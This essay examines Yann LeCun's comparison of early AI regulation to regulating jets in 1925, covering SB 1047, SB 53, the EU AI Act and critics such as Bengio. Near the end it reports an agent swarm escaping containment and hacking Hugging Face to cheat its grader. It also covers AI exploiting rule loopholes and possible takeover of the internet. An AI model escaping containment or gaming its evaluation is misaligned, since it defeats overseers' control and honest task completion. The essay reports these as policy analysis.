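# LeCun's jet airliner comparison and the argument that AI regulation is premature

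## What LeCun said and what the comparison claims

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has compared regulating research on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) at its present stage to regulating jet airliners in 1925, when nobody had yet built a jet engine. He has used the comparison in several forms since 2023 to argue that such regulation is premature.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist before he left the company in late 2025 and launched AMI Labs in Paris with $1.03 billion of seed money, as Capacity reported in *Don't listen to CEOs*.

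The comparison reflects a disagreement about where AI is heading. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are currently mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text and are the basis of current chatbots and agents. Hinton and Bengio fear that AI development could end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. They regard that as a possible existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. LeCun agrees that machines will one day outdo people in every domain, but he doubts that LLMs will lead there. That is why AMI Labs works on "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves. He also thinks the fear itself does damage. Axios, in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), quoted him calling talk of extinction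 "extremely destructive".

### Versions of the comparison, 2016 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg compared AI to aviation before LeCun's remarks. In February 2016 Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), where LeCun worked, gave an interview in Berlin to Mathias Döpfner, chief executive of the publisher Axel Springer. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* printed it on 28 February, according to CNN's *Mark Zuckerberg is 'very concerned' about ISIS threats* (2016). Zuckerberg said that talk of AI safety reminded him of someone in the 1800s worrying that planes, if they were ever built, might crash. He said that people built planes first and dealt with flight safety afterwards, and that there would be no planes if they had put safety first. He also expected machines to keep serving people "unless we really mess something up", as quoted in Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg*. His claim that early caution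 would have prevented aviation is bolder than the argument LeCun usually makes, that it would have been wasted effort.

LeCun's versions of the comparison date from the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and Bengio had signed it. In April LeCun discussed the letter with Andrew Ng, founder of DeepLearning.AI. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun asks how anyone could "design seatbelts for a car if the car doesn't exist", or make a jet engine safe before inventing the airplane. He thought it was premature to discuss how to make human-level AI safe before somebody had a blueprint for a system with at least a chance of reaching human intelligence.

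He put it more fully that month in a thread on X addressed to Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute. In the part preserved in the forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, he wrote that worrying about the alignment of superhuman AI (getting its goals to match what people want) was like worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He said engineers would make AI safe as they had made cars and airplanes safe, by "a process of iterative refinement", and that their mistakes might hurt some people but would not wipe out humanity. Without a "semi credible design", he added, the whole discussion was as pointless as debating the sex of angels.

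By June LeCun was setting the comparison in 1930. At a Meta press event in Paris, he said that asking people to talk about AI safety now was like asking them in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, reported the remark and noted that LeCun's father was an aeronautical engineer. TechSpot, drawing on the BBC, quotes LeCun as saying "Turbo-jets were not invented yet in 1930" and reports his point that human-level AI had not been invented yet either.

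The references to 1925 and the airline industry come from LeCun's interview with the Financial Times of 19 October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that regulating leading-edge AI models was like regulating the jet airline industry in 1925, before such aircraft existed. In a direct quotation beside the paraphrase, he calls the debate on existential risk "very premature" until somebody has a design for a system that can learn as well as a cat. Passengers were already flying in piston-engined airliners in 1925, so dropping the word "jet" from the comparison changes its meaning.

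LeCun returned to his cat comparison in May 2024, after a researcher leaving OpenAI wrote of the urgent need to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. He replied on X that first somebody needed "the beginning of a hint of a design" for a system that could outdo a house cat, a post that Slashdot quoted in *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*. In a further passage, which the Decision Management Community's blog reproduced as *Yann LeCun*, he compared this urgency to someone in 1925 urgently wanting to control aircraft that could carry hundreds of people across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He said such aircraft became safe through "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements", with no "magical recipe". He expected that AI would need years to become as smart as a cat and more years to match a human, and that people would make it safer as it grew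 smarter.

In June 2026, LeCun used the comparison to argue against a ban on superintelligence, which he likened to banning jet engines in 1920. He was replying to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who favoured a treaty.

### Worrying, regulating, banning

The year in the comparison has varied between 1920 and 1930, which makes little difference because the jet engine is still in the future each time. LeCun has also used the comparison against different positions, and this matters more. In the spring and summer of 2023, and again in May 2024, he was answering people who worried about the safety of future AI or wanted to work on it urgently. His Financial Times remark was about regulating the frontier models of the day, and his reply to Fukuyama was about a ban on superintelligence.

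A person could accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. For example, if research on controlling superhuman AI was premature in 2023, then the researchers were spending their time badly, but that implies little about what the law should be.

Frontier models already existed when the interview appeared, unlike jets in 1925. GPT-4 had been in use for seven months. The comparison therefore fits regulating frontier models only if the proposed rules address dangers from some later machine. LeCun's direct quotes in the interview, about existential risk and the cat, suggest that he was thinking of such rules.

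A government can ban a technology without knowing how to make it safe, provided it can define the technology well enough to enforce the ban. Ignorance of jet design would therefore have been a fairly weak objection to banning jet engines in 1920. A stronger objection, available in hindsight, is that the ban would have deprived the world of the cheap and safe long-distance travel that jets later provided. Here LeCun comes close to Zuckerberg's 2016 point that excessive caution can stop a good technology.

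### The argument in premises

LeCun made his case in talks, interviews and posts, a piece at a time. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody has a design for the AI system that people fear.
2. Without a design, nobody can make a machine safe or write sound rules for it.
3. Technologies become safe through iterative refinement: people build them, watch them fail on a small scale and correct them.
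4. Rules on research slow the growth of the knowledge that safety needs.

Therefore, governments should leave AI research free for now.

The claim that nobody has a design is a factual claim about the state of AI, so it can go out of date. LeCun supported it in 2023 by pointing to what machines could not yet do. He told Ng that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while fully self-driving cars did not yet exist. No robot could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. An LLM trained on about a trillion words, which would take a person about 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day, still had only a superficial grasp of the world. LeCun made a similar argument about cats. EconLog, quoting a *Wall Street Journal* column of October 2024, lists what he thought cats had and frontier models lacked: a mental model of the physical world, persistent memory, some ability to reason and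 the ability to plan.

LeCun also applied this premise to the safety of LLMs. In Paris he agreed with critics who called LLMs unsafe, but said that they were "not the future" and predicted that developers would almost completely abandon them within a few years. If he was right, safety rules written around LLMs would soon apply to a technology that developers had mostly stopped using.

The claim that making a thing safe depends on having a design for it is partly about fact and partly about policy. It is hard to dispute in engineering, at least for detailed work, since a designer of seatbelts needs to know something about the seats. A legislator may be in a different position, because a law can require tests, incident reports or compensation for victims without specifying any components. LeCun's examples all come from engineering, and he applies them to law without a separate argument. Much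 of the dispute about early regulation is about whether he is right to do so.

LeCun claims that technology has historically improved through iterative refinement, and he extends this claim to AI because he sees "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier advances. Iterative refinement works only if failures stay small enough for people to survive and learn from them. LeCun accepts this condition and thinks AI will meet it, which is why he says mistakes might hurt some people but would not end humanity.

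He also assumed that people would notice a danger in time and hold back. He wrote to Tegmark in the thread that, at worst, nobody would find a good way to make these systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. Readers argued over that sentence in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Transcript and Brief Response to Twitter Conversation* (2023). Some took it as a claim of zero risk. One commenter read it more charitably, as a belief that people will see the threat and stop. On that reading, the real disagreement is about how much warning there will be and how reliably a company such as Meta would stop building a system it could not make safe. This seems the better interpretation, and it makes the argument easier to test. It also means that LeCun's argument depends on institutions that can detect a danger and halt a project, which are a good part of what advocates of regulation want to build.

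The last premise is a prediction about the effects of policy. LeCun told Ng that calls to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism" and that regulating research would only reduce the knowledge people could use to make the technology better and safer. He told the Financial Times that such regulation was "incredibly counterproductive". He also complained there about regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they govern, often by shutting out competitors. That objection could be right even if the jet comparison were wrong.

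Even if we accept all four premises, the conclusion also depends on judging that the knowledge lost by restricting research matters more than the harm early rules might prevent. LeCun can easily make that judgement because he thinks the chance of catastrophe is close to zero. Someone who puts the chance at a few percent could accept the same premises and still want rules.

### Research and products

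The conclusion covers research only. LeCun opposes research regulation, meaning rules on developing or training an AI system whether or not anyone else uses it, but accepts product regulation, meaning rules on AI systems that companies offer to users or put to a particular use. He told Ng that governments should obviously step in when a product endangers the public, as they do with drugs, cars and airplanes. In posts on X in the autumn of 2023, he wrote that he was not against regulation and that rules on deploying products were useful for safety. He objected to limits on research based on computing power or model size, and to anything that would make open-source AI illegal or difficult, including open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

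During the talk with Ng, an audience member asked what would make a pause a good idea. LeCun answered that if a company deploys a product on a small scale and people identify real harm, as opposed to imagined harm, the company should stop deploying it. He said research should continue regardless. He thought it very difficult to identify harm before it occurs, and pointed to the first cars, which had poor brakes and no seatbelts and drove on roads without traffic signals. People fixed these problems one by one, and eventually an agency made sure that the products were safe. So LeCun does expect a regulator for AI, but he expects it to arrive after the product and to work from evidence of actual damage.

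The boundary is less clear than this suggests. In the same talk, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development and no longer research, because the company had become commercial and kept its methods secret. But the letter he was criticising asked for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, and the leading companies train such models in order to sell them. By his own classification, much of what the signatories wanted to pause was therefore product development. He called stopping product development "a question" and returned to discussing products already available to the public. That leaves open who, if anyone, may set rules for a commercial model while a company is training it and using it internally.

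Ng agreed with him almost entirely but made one exception. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on containment measures for certain experiments with recombinant DNA. Ng thought they were right to do so, because a pathogen can escape from a laboratory, and then even the most powerful governments cannot switch it off. This exception implies that research itself sometimes needs rules, when a laboratory accident could spread beyond control. Ng saw no realistic risk of that kind in AI, partly because a government can make a company shut down its servers. But that reason applies only to models that stay on a company's servers. Meta had offered its LLaMA model to selected researchers earlier in 2023, and as Kahn noted, the full set of weights soon leaked online, where many other people put it to use.

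## The case for waiting

In 2024 California nearly adopted the kind of law LeCun had warned against, so people who argue for waiting can cite an actual bill as well as the jet comparison. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February. LeCun and Ng opposed it, while Hinton and Bengio supported it. Both houses passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

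The final text, as it appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data), if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and more than $10 million.

SB 1047 regulated both research and products. Some duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill prohibited release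 if there was an unreasonable risk of such harm, and from 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year.

### Rules without a design

If nobody knows how a dangerous AI system will work, lawmakers have to base their rules on some feature of existing systems. That feature may turn out to have little to do with the danger. By then, companies and regulators will have built their routines around the rules, so the rules will be hard to change.

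SB 1047 used the scale of training as its measure of danger. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains that such a measure works while larger training runs are the main source of new abilities, but can fail when developers improve models in other ways. For example, letting a model reason for longer as it answers can make it more capable without crossing any training threshold. Caputo thought that gains from larger training runs might be ending. They have continued, but the weakness he identified doesn't depend on their ending.

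Cost is an unreliable measure too. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* pointed out in July 2024 that computing was getting cheaper and developers were using it more efficiently, so companies might never need to spend $100 million on a frontier model, in which case the law would not apply. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have revised the computing threshold, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation. In this case the badly aimed rule would have done too little, which is a reason to doubt its value, but it would hardly have threatened research.

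Newsom (2024) relied on the same kind of objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, writing that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so the public could get "a false sense of security". He described AI as "a technology still in its infancy". But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he wanted "proactive guardrails". His veto is weak support for LeCun's position, because he rejected this bill without accepting that governments should wait.

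Some people who favour regulation share the worry about timing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed safety standards, reporting requirements and possibly licences for frontier models. But they warned that "premature government action could risk ossification" and excessive or badly targeted burdens, and thought that licensing the AI systems of 2023 might be more burdensome than the risks justified. They suggested starting with standards and reporting, from which regulators would learn about the technology, and keeping licences for activities where evidence pointed to large-scale harm. This seems right to the extent that reporting requirements specify little about how a model must work, so regulators have less to get wrong.

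The economist John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution makes a broader version of the argument. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technologists, 16 of them Nobel laureates, published a statement saying that policymakers "must act now" to understand the economics of AI and build guardrails for it. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) quotes Cochrane's reply that they would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine, and said that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Noah Smith made the related point on his blog Noahpinion that James Watt, in 1765, could not have predicted most uses of steam power and so could not have known whether it would create more jobs than it destroyed.

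Cochrane developed his view in the Cato Institute podcast *AI Must We Act Now*. He said airplanes were dangerous at first, yet no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps. He wants anyone proposing a rule to identify a market failure, show that the rule would fix it and consider how the regulator might fail. Until then, he thinks, governments can respond to problems as they appear. That approach is sensible for job losses, the statement's main concern, because governments can track them in monthly statistics. It is less convincing for a sudden disaster, when a response may come too late.

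### Technology and applications

Ng objected to SB 1047 mainly because it regulated a technology rather than its applications. He defines a technology as a tool with many possible uses, and an application as a particular use that meets a need. *Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) gives the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, an electric car, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. That might mean fewer guided bombs, but it would also mean no blenders or dialysis machines. A regulator can work out what makes a blender safe by looking at blenders, and can ban some types of munition outright, but inspecting the motor wouldn't show what makes a blender safe or which munitions to ban.

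Ng supported some rules. In another letter, *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions*, he said he would welcome a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and standard ways of marking AI-generated content. Newsom partly adopted Ng's distinction, objecting that SB 1047 did not take into account whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction* (2026) later used the same reasoning to criticise one of Newsom's executive orders, arguing that a tool for summarising meeting notes should not have to meet the same standards as one for predictive policing.

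The motor example works well for ordinary harms, because a hospital regulator knows far more than a model developer about what can go wrong in a hospital. The example also shows why it would be a mistake to impose strict liability, which would make a developer pay for any harm, however careful it had been. But the final version of SB 1047 required "reasonable care", so Ng's complaint that no developer could guarantee compliance applies more to his hypothetical motor law than to the bill.

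The motor example works less well for deliberate misuse. Someone planning a cyberattack will not submit the application for approval. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that governments have no way to enforce limits on use once a company has released an unsafe system. Ng pointed out in his letter that nobody knows how to stop people from fine-tuning an open model to remove its safeguards, which supports Mowshowitz's argument. Ng concluded that it would be unfair to hold the developer responsible, but one could equally conclude that the last good opportunity to check a model is just before its release. Which conclusion is better depends on how much harm the model could do, and the motor example leaves that out because a motor adds so little to a bomb.

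### Open models, universities and start-ups

LeCun's most dramatic predictions concerned open research. In a post on 12 July 2024, he wrote that SB 1047 would "essentially kill open source AI" and significantly slow or stop innovation (reproduced in Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*). He thought that start-ups and university work on large models both depended on open-source AI, and said that Meta would survive without it but start-ups would "just die" (quoted in Lovely, 2024, *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*).

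The bill's thresholds spared universities and ordinary start-ups, which do not spend $100 million on a training run. The bill could have harmed them only indirectly, if richer companies stopped giving away the models they rely on. Understanding AI gave the best account of why that might happen. A developer's obligations extended to derivatives, meaning copies of its model, whether or not other people had modified them. Meta could train a model to refuse to help with cyberattacks, but it could not prevent a stranger from downloading the model and undoing that training. It was also unclear whether Meta could defend itself in court by showing that the model had helped far more people to stop attacks than to carry them out. Meta's lawyers might therefore have advised it to keep its largest models closed.

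Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a different argument about universities. Kohler (2024) reports in *All Eyes on Sacramento* that she worried nobody would build on a model its developer might have to shut down. Wiener amended the bill so that the shutdown duty applied only to models under the developer's control, which largely answers her concern for downloaded copies.

The bill's sponsors also said in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that developers could still release covered models openly after safety tests. The bill provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster to give researchers and start-ups access to the machines they lacked. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Wiener recalled that technology companies had threatened to leave California over its 2018 privacy law and then stayed. Mowshowitz, who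 also supported the bill, told Understanding AI that if it stopped a release, that was a sign that the release should not happen.

LeCun identified a real risk but exaggerated its size. Meta's Llama 3.1, the most powerful open-weight model when it was released in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, less than half the bill's threshold. The new duties would not have applied to models of that size. The likely danger was that the best models would stay closed and researchers would have to work with weaker ones. This would have seriously set back academic work on frontier models, but open-source AI would have continued.

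Because of the veto, nobody can check LeCun's prediction directly. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, made a related forecast. He told The Markup that if SB 1047 passed, open models from overseas, probably from China, would overtake American ones within a year. The best open-weight models are now Chinese even though the bill failed, though SB 1047 might have made the American position worse still.

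### Regulatory capture

Opponents of early rules also suspect the motives behind them. Large firms can afford lawyers, auditors and safety teams, so they may welcome requirements that smaller rivals cannot meet. A company that tells a government how dangerous AI is may also get to help write the rules. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them, and that regulators who depended on industry for expertise might come to favour it. The 24 co-authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

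The theory of regulatory capture doesn't fit SB 1047 well. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle serious AI risks as matters of national security. Microsoft was officially neutral, according to Lovely, although it belonged to a trade group that fought the bill. These companies showed no sign of seeing the bill as a way to shut out competitors. The bill's cost threshold doesn't fit the theory either, since it placed duties on the largest developers and exempted nearly everyone else.

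Their opposition does not fully refute the theory. A large company might prefer no rules to rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, yet still shape any law that looked likely to pass. Anthropic asked for extensive changes to SB 1047, got some of them, and then gave the bill measured support. This shows influence over the text, but one of its main requests, for less enforcement before any harm occurred, would have helped any covered developer. Companies that opposed the bill had interests too. Meta, LeCun's employer at the time, was giving away its models as a business strategy. The sounder conclusion is that the risk of capture depends on the type of rule. It is much greater with a licence that only established firms can obtain than with a reporting duty that begins at $100 million.

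### Restrictions on access in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). LeCun attacked the restrictions at the VivaTech fair in Paris. Kitson (2026), in *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*, describes them as a block on foreigners and quotes LeCun saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" and comparing the restrictions to a ban on the printing press.

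LeCun expanded on this in a speech at the United Nations' Open Source Week the same month. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. LeCun expects AI assistants to supply most of the information people receive, and he said that democracy and cultural diversity will be endangered if a handful of American and Chinese companies own all the assistants. He proposed that countries train a shared open model together, each keeping its own data and exchanging only the model's parameters. He considered the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapon recipes "very widely overstated" and called limits on access "medieval obscurantism".

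The printing press comparison supports a different claim from the jet comparison. Printing presses already existed when rulers tried to control them, so the comparison implies that restricting access to knowledge would be wrong even for a mature technology, rather than that regulators should wait for a design. It also goes further than LeCun's defence of research, because the Commerce Department was restricting finished models, and he had previously accepted rules on products. The two positions are consistent only if the dangers of wide access are as small as he believes.

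Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, took a more moderate position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They call a government measure extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They argue that a measure should have a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

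Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is practical. Controls on nuclear weapons have been expensive but somewhat enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck, and open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced ones. To keep dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather spend the effort on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. For example, governments could improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and help hospitals and power grids find flaws in their software. Programs that find such flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

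This is probably the strongest current argument against tight control of frontier models, because it can hold even if the dangers are real. It still leaves room for lighter measures. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time to prepare, and they list transparency and auditing requirements among the measures both sides can support. They also admit that the US government has so far done little to build resilience. If that continues, delaying the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months becomes more valuable.

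### The cost of SB 53 and the EU AI Act

California adopted SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047. Its main duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenues above $500 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a transparency report for each model they release. The law does not set a standard they must meet. It still affects research, because the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes risks from developing and storing a model, and large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

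SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following later, and in July National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026) advised companies on their obligations under it. The law's future is not assured, because President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 seeking to pre-empt state AI laws. Newsom's office denounced the order in *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025).

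SB 53's direct costs look small. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Setting New Standards for Frontier AI Safety Disclosures* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top category. The revenue threshold for that category exempts universities and most start-ups from the heaviest duties. Because the law requires developers to explain their precautions but sets no safety standard for release, it gives Meta's lawyers much less reason to advise against open models than SB 1047 did.

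The European Union's AI Act goes further. Its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Caputo explains that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and that its provider must evaluate and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. That threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, low enough to cover a model the size of Llama 3.1. The argument about open releases has more force against the Act, because it imposes substantive duties on providers of models that researchers actually download. However, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the incident-reporting rules may require too little and let serious cases go unreported.

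These judgements are based on the text of the laws, not on any measured effect on research or open releases. Convincing evidence of an effect would have to show that a developer withheld or delayed a model because of the law rather than because of competition, cost or its own safety concerns. SB 53 has applied for less than a year, and only a few companies train models large enough to fall under its main duties.

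## The case for rules before the technology is finished

Most people who want early rules agree with LeCun that engineers learn from failures, but disagree with him about whether AI's failures will stay small and about who will stop a company that ignores the warnings.

### Failures nobody can undo

In 2023 TIME asked LeCun why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world. He said his opponents were imagining someone who builds the first transatlantic jet, skips the tests, puts a thousand people aboard and hopes "it doesn't blow up". He said that would be stupid, and that airliners had become safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors inserted a note into his answer pointing out that thousands of passengers had died in that process of trial and error.

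LeCun and the editors can both be right. Manufacturers tested their jets, but the tests missed some faults and passengers died. Even after the worst crashes, other people could find the cause and fix the remaining planes. Bengio fears that an AI system much smarter than people could fail in a way that leaves nobody able to try again. The safety record of airliners cannot settle whether he is right, because it includes no failures of that kind.

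LeCun replies that nobody will switch on a superintelligence in one step. He told TIME that designers would make one safe by hard-wiring objectives into it, so that "by construction" it could not produce an output that broke its guardrails. He thought writing the guardrails would be easier than people supposed, because it resembles writing laws for humans.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio draws the opposite lesson from the law. If developers give an AI system a goal and safety rules in ordinary language, and the system can't easily reach the goal within the rules, it will search for an action that reaches the goal and satisfies the rules as written, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax code. Legislators close those loopholes one at a time, after companies have used them. Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to fix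 the rules for a system smarter than the best legal team. His argument shows that LeCun's design relies on someone writing good rules in advance, which LeCun considers premature when a government does it, though it doesn't show that the design would fail.

Releasing an open-weight model is a much less dramatic irreversible step: a company can't recall the model once people have downloaded it. LeCun told TIME that open generative models had been available for years without the massive misuse that critics predicted. A year later, Bengio countered in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024) that people were using one open model on a massive scale to generate child pornography, against its terms of use, and that nobody could withdraw it. Society has survived that harm, so the example doesn't refute iterative refinement, but it does mean that developers can correct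 only the next model.

A failure in the summer of 2026 fits both accounts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, to cheat on their assigned tasks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledged that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. LeCun could fairly call this a small failure of the kind engineers learn from. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved no better might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, the small failure is useful only if developers correct its cause before they build the more capable swarm.

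### The years it takes to make a rule

The British scholar David Collingridge described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change a young technology cheaply, but they don't yet know which of its effects will be harmful. By the time they know, businesses, jobs and other technologies have developed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

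LeCun's case relies on the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, and the case for early rules relies on the second. Collingridge thought forecasts of social effects would usually be poor, and he advised people to prefer choices they could easily correct later. He did not recommend regulating everything early. His advice counts against releasing the weights of a model whose dangers nobody has checked, and also against creating an elaborate licensing system that would be hard to dismantle.

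Bengio adds that no one knows when human-level AI will arrive, while laws, regulators and treaties take years or even decades to set up. If governments wait until the system exists, they may finish too late. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, for example, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. The original proposal had no separate rules for these models, which later became the most important kind of AI. Because the EU had started early, lawmakers could add those rules during the negotiations.

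Governments can move faster when they are frightened. In September 2026 Bengio noted how quickly they had acted at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic and said that AI was nearing a similar point, as quoted in The News International's *AI regulation could be nearing dramatic shift* (2026). This weakens his earlier argument, but perhaps only slightly, because in 2020 governments already had health agencies, quarantine powers and vaccine laboratories. When the US government acted suddenly against Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had to use export controls, which were made for another purpose.

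Drug regulation suggests that existing institutions can guard against a danger they don't understand. Bengio mentions thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, as a case of companies putting profit before the public. In 1960, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the drug because the manufacturer's evidence of safety was inadequate. She did not know then that it harmed unborn children. A 1938 law allowed her to demand the evidence, so she didn't need to know how the drug worked. LeCun could point out that Congress passed that law only after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people, and that it regulated the sale of products, a kind of regulation he accepts. Still, the case is a good counterexample to the idea that sound rules must wait for knowledge of the particular hazard.

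Acting early can also waste time. Amodei, who now wants to slow AI development, wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. For 2023, this is close to LeCun's own position. Amodei thinks extra time would be useful now because researchers can learn from current models what goes wrong. But his argument is about slowing development, and a government could have used the three years since 2023 to hire experts and draft reporting rules without slowing it.

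### Technologies that never became safe

LeCun's comparison uses a technology we already know turned out well. In the Munk Debate on AI in June 2023, he gave more examples, including writing, the printing press and trains, all of which frightened people at first. Picking such cases afterwards creates survivorship bias, the error of judging a whole group by the members that succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a new technology is to become safe. Airships also frightened people, and airlines stopped using them to carry passengers after a series of disasters. Some pesticides and food additives turned out to be as harmful as critics feared.

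The best reply is that engineers found the good designs by trying, failing and adding firewalls and extinguishers, not by luck. There are far more ways to build an engine that catches fire than one that doesn't. So LeCun only needs to claim that iteration usually makes technologies safe, not that they are usually safe from the start. Airships even support him a little, because their failures were visible and people stopped using them before the harm grew much larger.

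Leaded petrol is a harder case for LeCun's argument. Companies began selling it in the 1920s, when some doctors were already warning that lead was poisonous, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Engineers kept refining engines throughout, but the lead stayed until governments acted, because the harm was spread thinly over people who could not trace it to a particular car. Iteration works best when a failure is obvious and its cause is easy to find, as with an engine fire. It is uncertain whether AI's failures will be like that, and we can't infer the answer from jets or leaded petrol. The survivorship objection therefore removes a reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that we should expect disaster.

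### Whether companies will stop

Bengio thinks LeCun underestimates commercial pressure when he predicts that nobody would deploy an unsafe system. A company collects the profit from a risky product, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. He also thinks uncertainty makes it easy for developers to deceive themselves into believing they will find a solution in time.

Competition makes it harder for even a well-meaning company to stop. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slower pace, and leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with him within a day. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma. Even if two companies would both be safer if both slowed down, each has a reason to continue whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the company can take the rival's customers by continuing. If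 the rival continues, the company loses ground by slowing down and makes the world only a little safer. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell after the calls for restraint.

Some evidence supports LeCun. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Amodei also describes a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. So companies do sometimes hold back, and competition for staff can make them more cautious as well as less. But Amodei still wants legislation, even though he has every reason to emphasise this effect.

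LeCun's prediction also assumes that the danger begins with deployment. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to break into the grader that scored their work, and the attack did not require OpenAI to release a product. A company can keep every unsafe system off the market and still have an accident with one that it is testing or using internally.

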